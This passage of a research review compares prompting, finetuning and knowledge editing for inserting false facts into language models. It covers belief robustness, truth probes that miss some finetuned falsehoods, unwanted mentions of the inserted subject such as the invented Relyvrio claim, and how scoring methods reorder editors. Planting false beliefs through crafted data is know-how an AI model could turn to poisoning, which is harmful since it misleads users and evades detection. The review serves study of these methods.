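Finetuned facts usually survived, except for many of the egregious ones. A model finetuned on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Longer reasoning made little difference to finetuned facts. The researchers let Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens on six facts and found no consistent drop.

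All 24 facts are meant to be false, so here too a model that abandons one may be correcting an error. The instruction to ignore recent finetuning also affects a prompted model differently, because its weights still favor the true answer. Telling it to rely on what it actually believes in effect tells it to ignore the prompt.

The influence of the text also depends on where it appears. Of the placements that Slocum and colleagues compared, the system prompt had the weakest influence and a web page found by the model the strongest. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the true facts, finetuned models became much less likely to give the false answer. When it returned the false account, the original model often went along with it. For egregious facts, repeating the claim in a finetuned model's system prompt made the model less likely to accept it. A fact supplied as a search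 result might therefore withstand a challenge better than their prompted facts did, but they do not report that test.

AlphaEdit did poorly partly because it is designed to link one subject to one object, while the inserted stories had many connected parts. Breaking the stories into short claims often removed the context that connected those parts. Using more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help.

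The researchers also examined the models' internal states with a classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones. After either prompting or finetuning, it usually labeled the inserted fact true and the original fact false. The classifier can therefore label a prompted fact true even if the model abandons that fact when questioned. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, they trained classifiers to pick out inserted falsehoods. These classifiers caught most of the falsehoods, but missed the finetuned facts about later events and three of the five finetuned facts about earlier events.

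Finetuned facts may not always affect practical tasks. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026), researchers trained models on invented documents about factory farming, gig work and medical overdiagnosis. The models' attitudes changed on closely related questions, but not on loosely related questions or practical tasks. The experiment measured attitudes rather than particular facts, so it limits how far the earlier result applies but doesn't contradict it.

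### Finetuned models that bring up the fact unprompted

Appendix C of *Believe It or Not* reports that finetuning a model on a false fact can make it mention the subject of that fact where it isn't wanted. One such fact was that the drug Relyvrio had shown strong results against the nerve disease ALS and won unanimous support from a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) committee. A model finetuned on this claim mentioned Relyvrio when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues tested questions on closely related topics, distantly related ones, and unrelated ones containing words that might trigger a mention. Finetuning on the invented documents alone made such mentions much more common than in the original model.

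The finetuned models mention the subject of the invented documents more often than the original model does. This resembles the priming that follows training on a single surprising text, and Slocum and colleagues attribute it to training on so many documents about one subject. Adding ordinary web documents to the training data reduced the effect, as did putting a fixed tag before each invented document, which taught the model to associate the fact with the tag. With both measures, the finetuned models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model.

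The appendix compares finetuned models with the original one but describes no equivalent test of prompted models, so it cannot show whether prompting causes more or fewer unwanted mentions than finetuning. Testing prompted models would be simple, since the researchers already had the prompts and the questions. In other experiments, assistants brought up a user's hobbies in unrelated answers, which shows that prompted facts can also cause unwanted mentions, but those experiments used different facts and models.

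Whether a mention counts as useful or intrusive also depends partly on the scoring. Citing Marconi's research in advice about a finance course counted as successful use of the fact. Mentioning Relyvrio in an answer about how the FDA evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases counted toward the unwanted effect, though a real drug decision would be a sensible example in that answer.

### How the scoring method changes the ranking

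The scoring method can even change which editor ranks first. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) scored the same editors on the same questions in three ways. Token matching uses teacher forcing and checks whether each token of the expected answer is the model's top choice. Multiple choice checks whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. The third method has the model generate 20 tokens and checks whether they contain the expected answer. The table shows results for GPT-J with 16 edits at a time. In-context editing put all 16 facts in the prompt, while the retrieval method added only the four that best matched the question.

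| Method | CounterFact: token matching | CounterFact: multiple choice | CounterFact: written answer | RippleEdits: written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5% | 61.4% | 20.0% | 54.3% |
| In-context | 39.1% | 79.4% | 51.1% | 47.8% |
| Retrieval | 36.5% | 80.0% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| MEMIT | 31.2% | 86.6% | 46.2% | 47.5% |
| LoRA | 35.6% | 68.8% | 44.2% | 53.7% |

On CounterFact, MEMIT ranks first of the four editors by multiple choice, the method its developers used, and last by token matching. It ranks third for written answers, although the paper's text also puts it last there. Multiple choice compares only two answers, so it can count an edit as successful even if a user would never see its effect.

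On RippleEdits, the unedited model scores higher than every editing method when the models write out their answers. Many of the questions have answers that should stay the same, and a model that ignores the edit gets those right. Under token matching, the unedited model scores lowest, at 35.3%, and in-context editing scores highest, at 62.6%. Cohen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by excluding failed edits. They also supplied one fact at a time, whereas in-context editing here added 15 other facts, mostly irrelevant.

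Searching a model's output for the expected answer produces false successes, where a wrong answer is counted as correct. One model was given "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" to complete, with Rome as the expected answer. It wrote about the Italian Parliament and later added that De Gasperi was born in Rome, so the search counted the answer as correct. The search can also miss a right answer because of a capital letter, such as "Lithium" instead of "lithium". Pohl and colleagues checked 200 cases by hand and found that false successes became more common beyond about 30 tokens, and that this probably gave the retrieval method an unfair advantage over in-context editing in longer answers.

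A language model can judge the meaning of an answer instead. On the hand-checked cases, Qwen2.5-32B agreed with people 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with 88% to 92% for exact matching. But a judge also needs rules for answers that do not mention the fact. For practical tasks, *Believe It or Not* instructed the judge to treat a generic answer as ambiguous and left such answers out of the score. For questions about the fact's consequences, it instructed the judge to count an answer that never mentions the false fact as agreeing with the truth. Under that rule, a model that brings up the inserted fact at every opportunity will tend to score higher than one that uses it sparingly.
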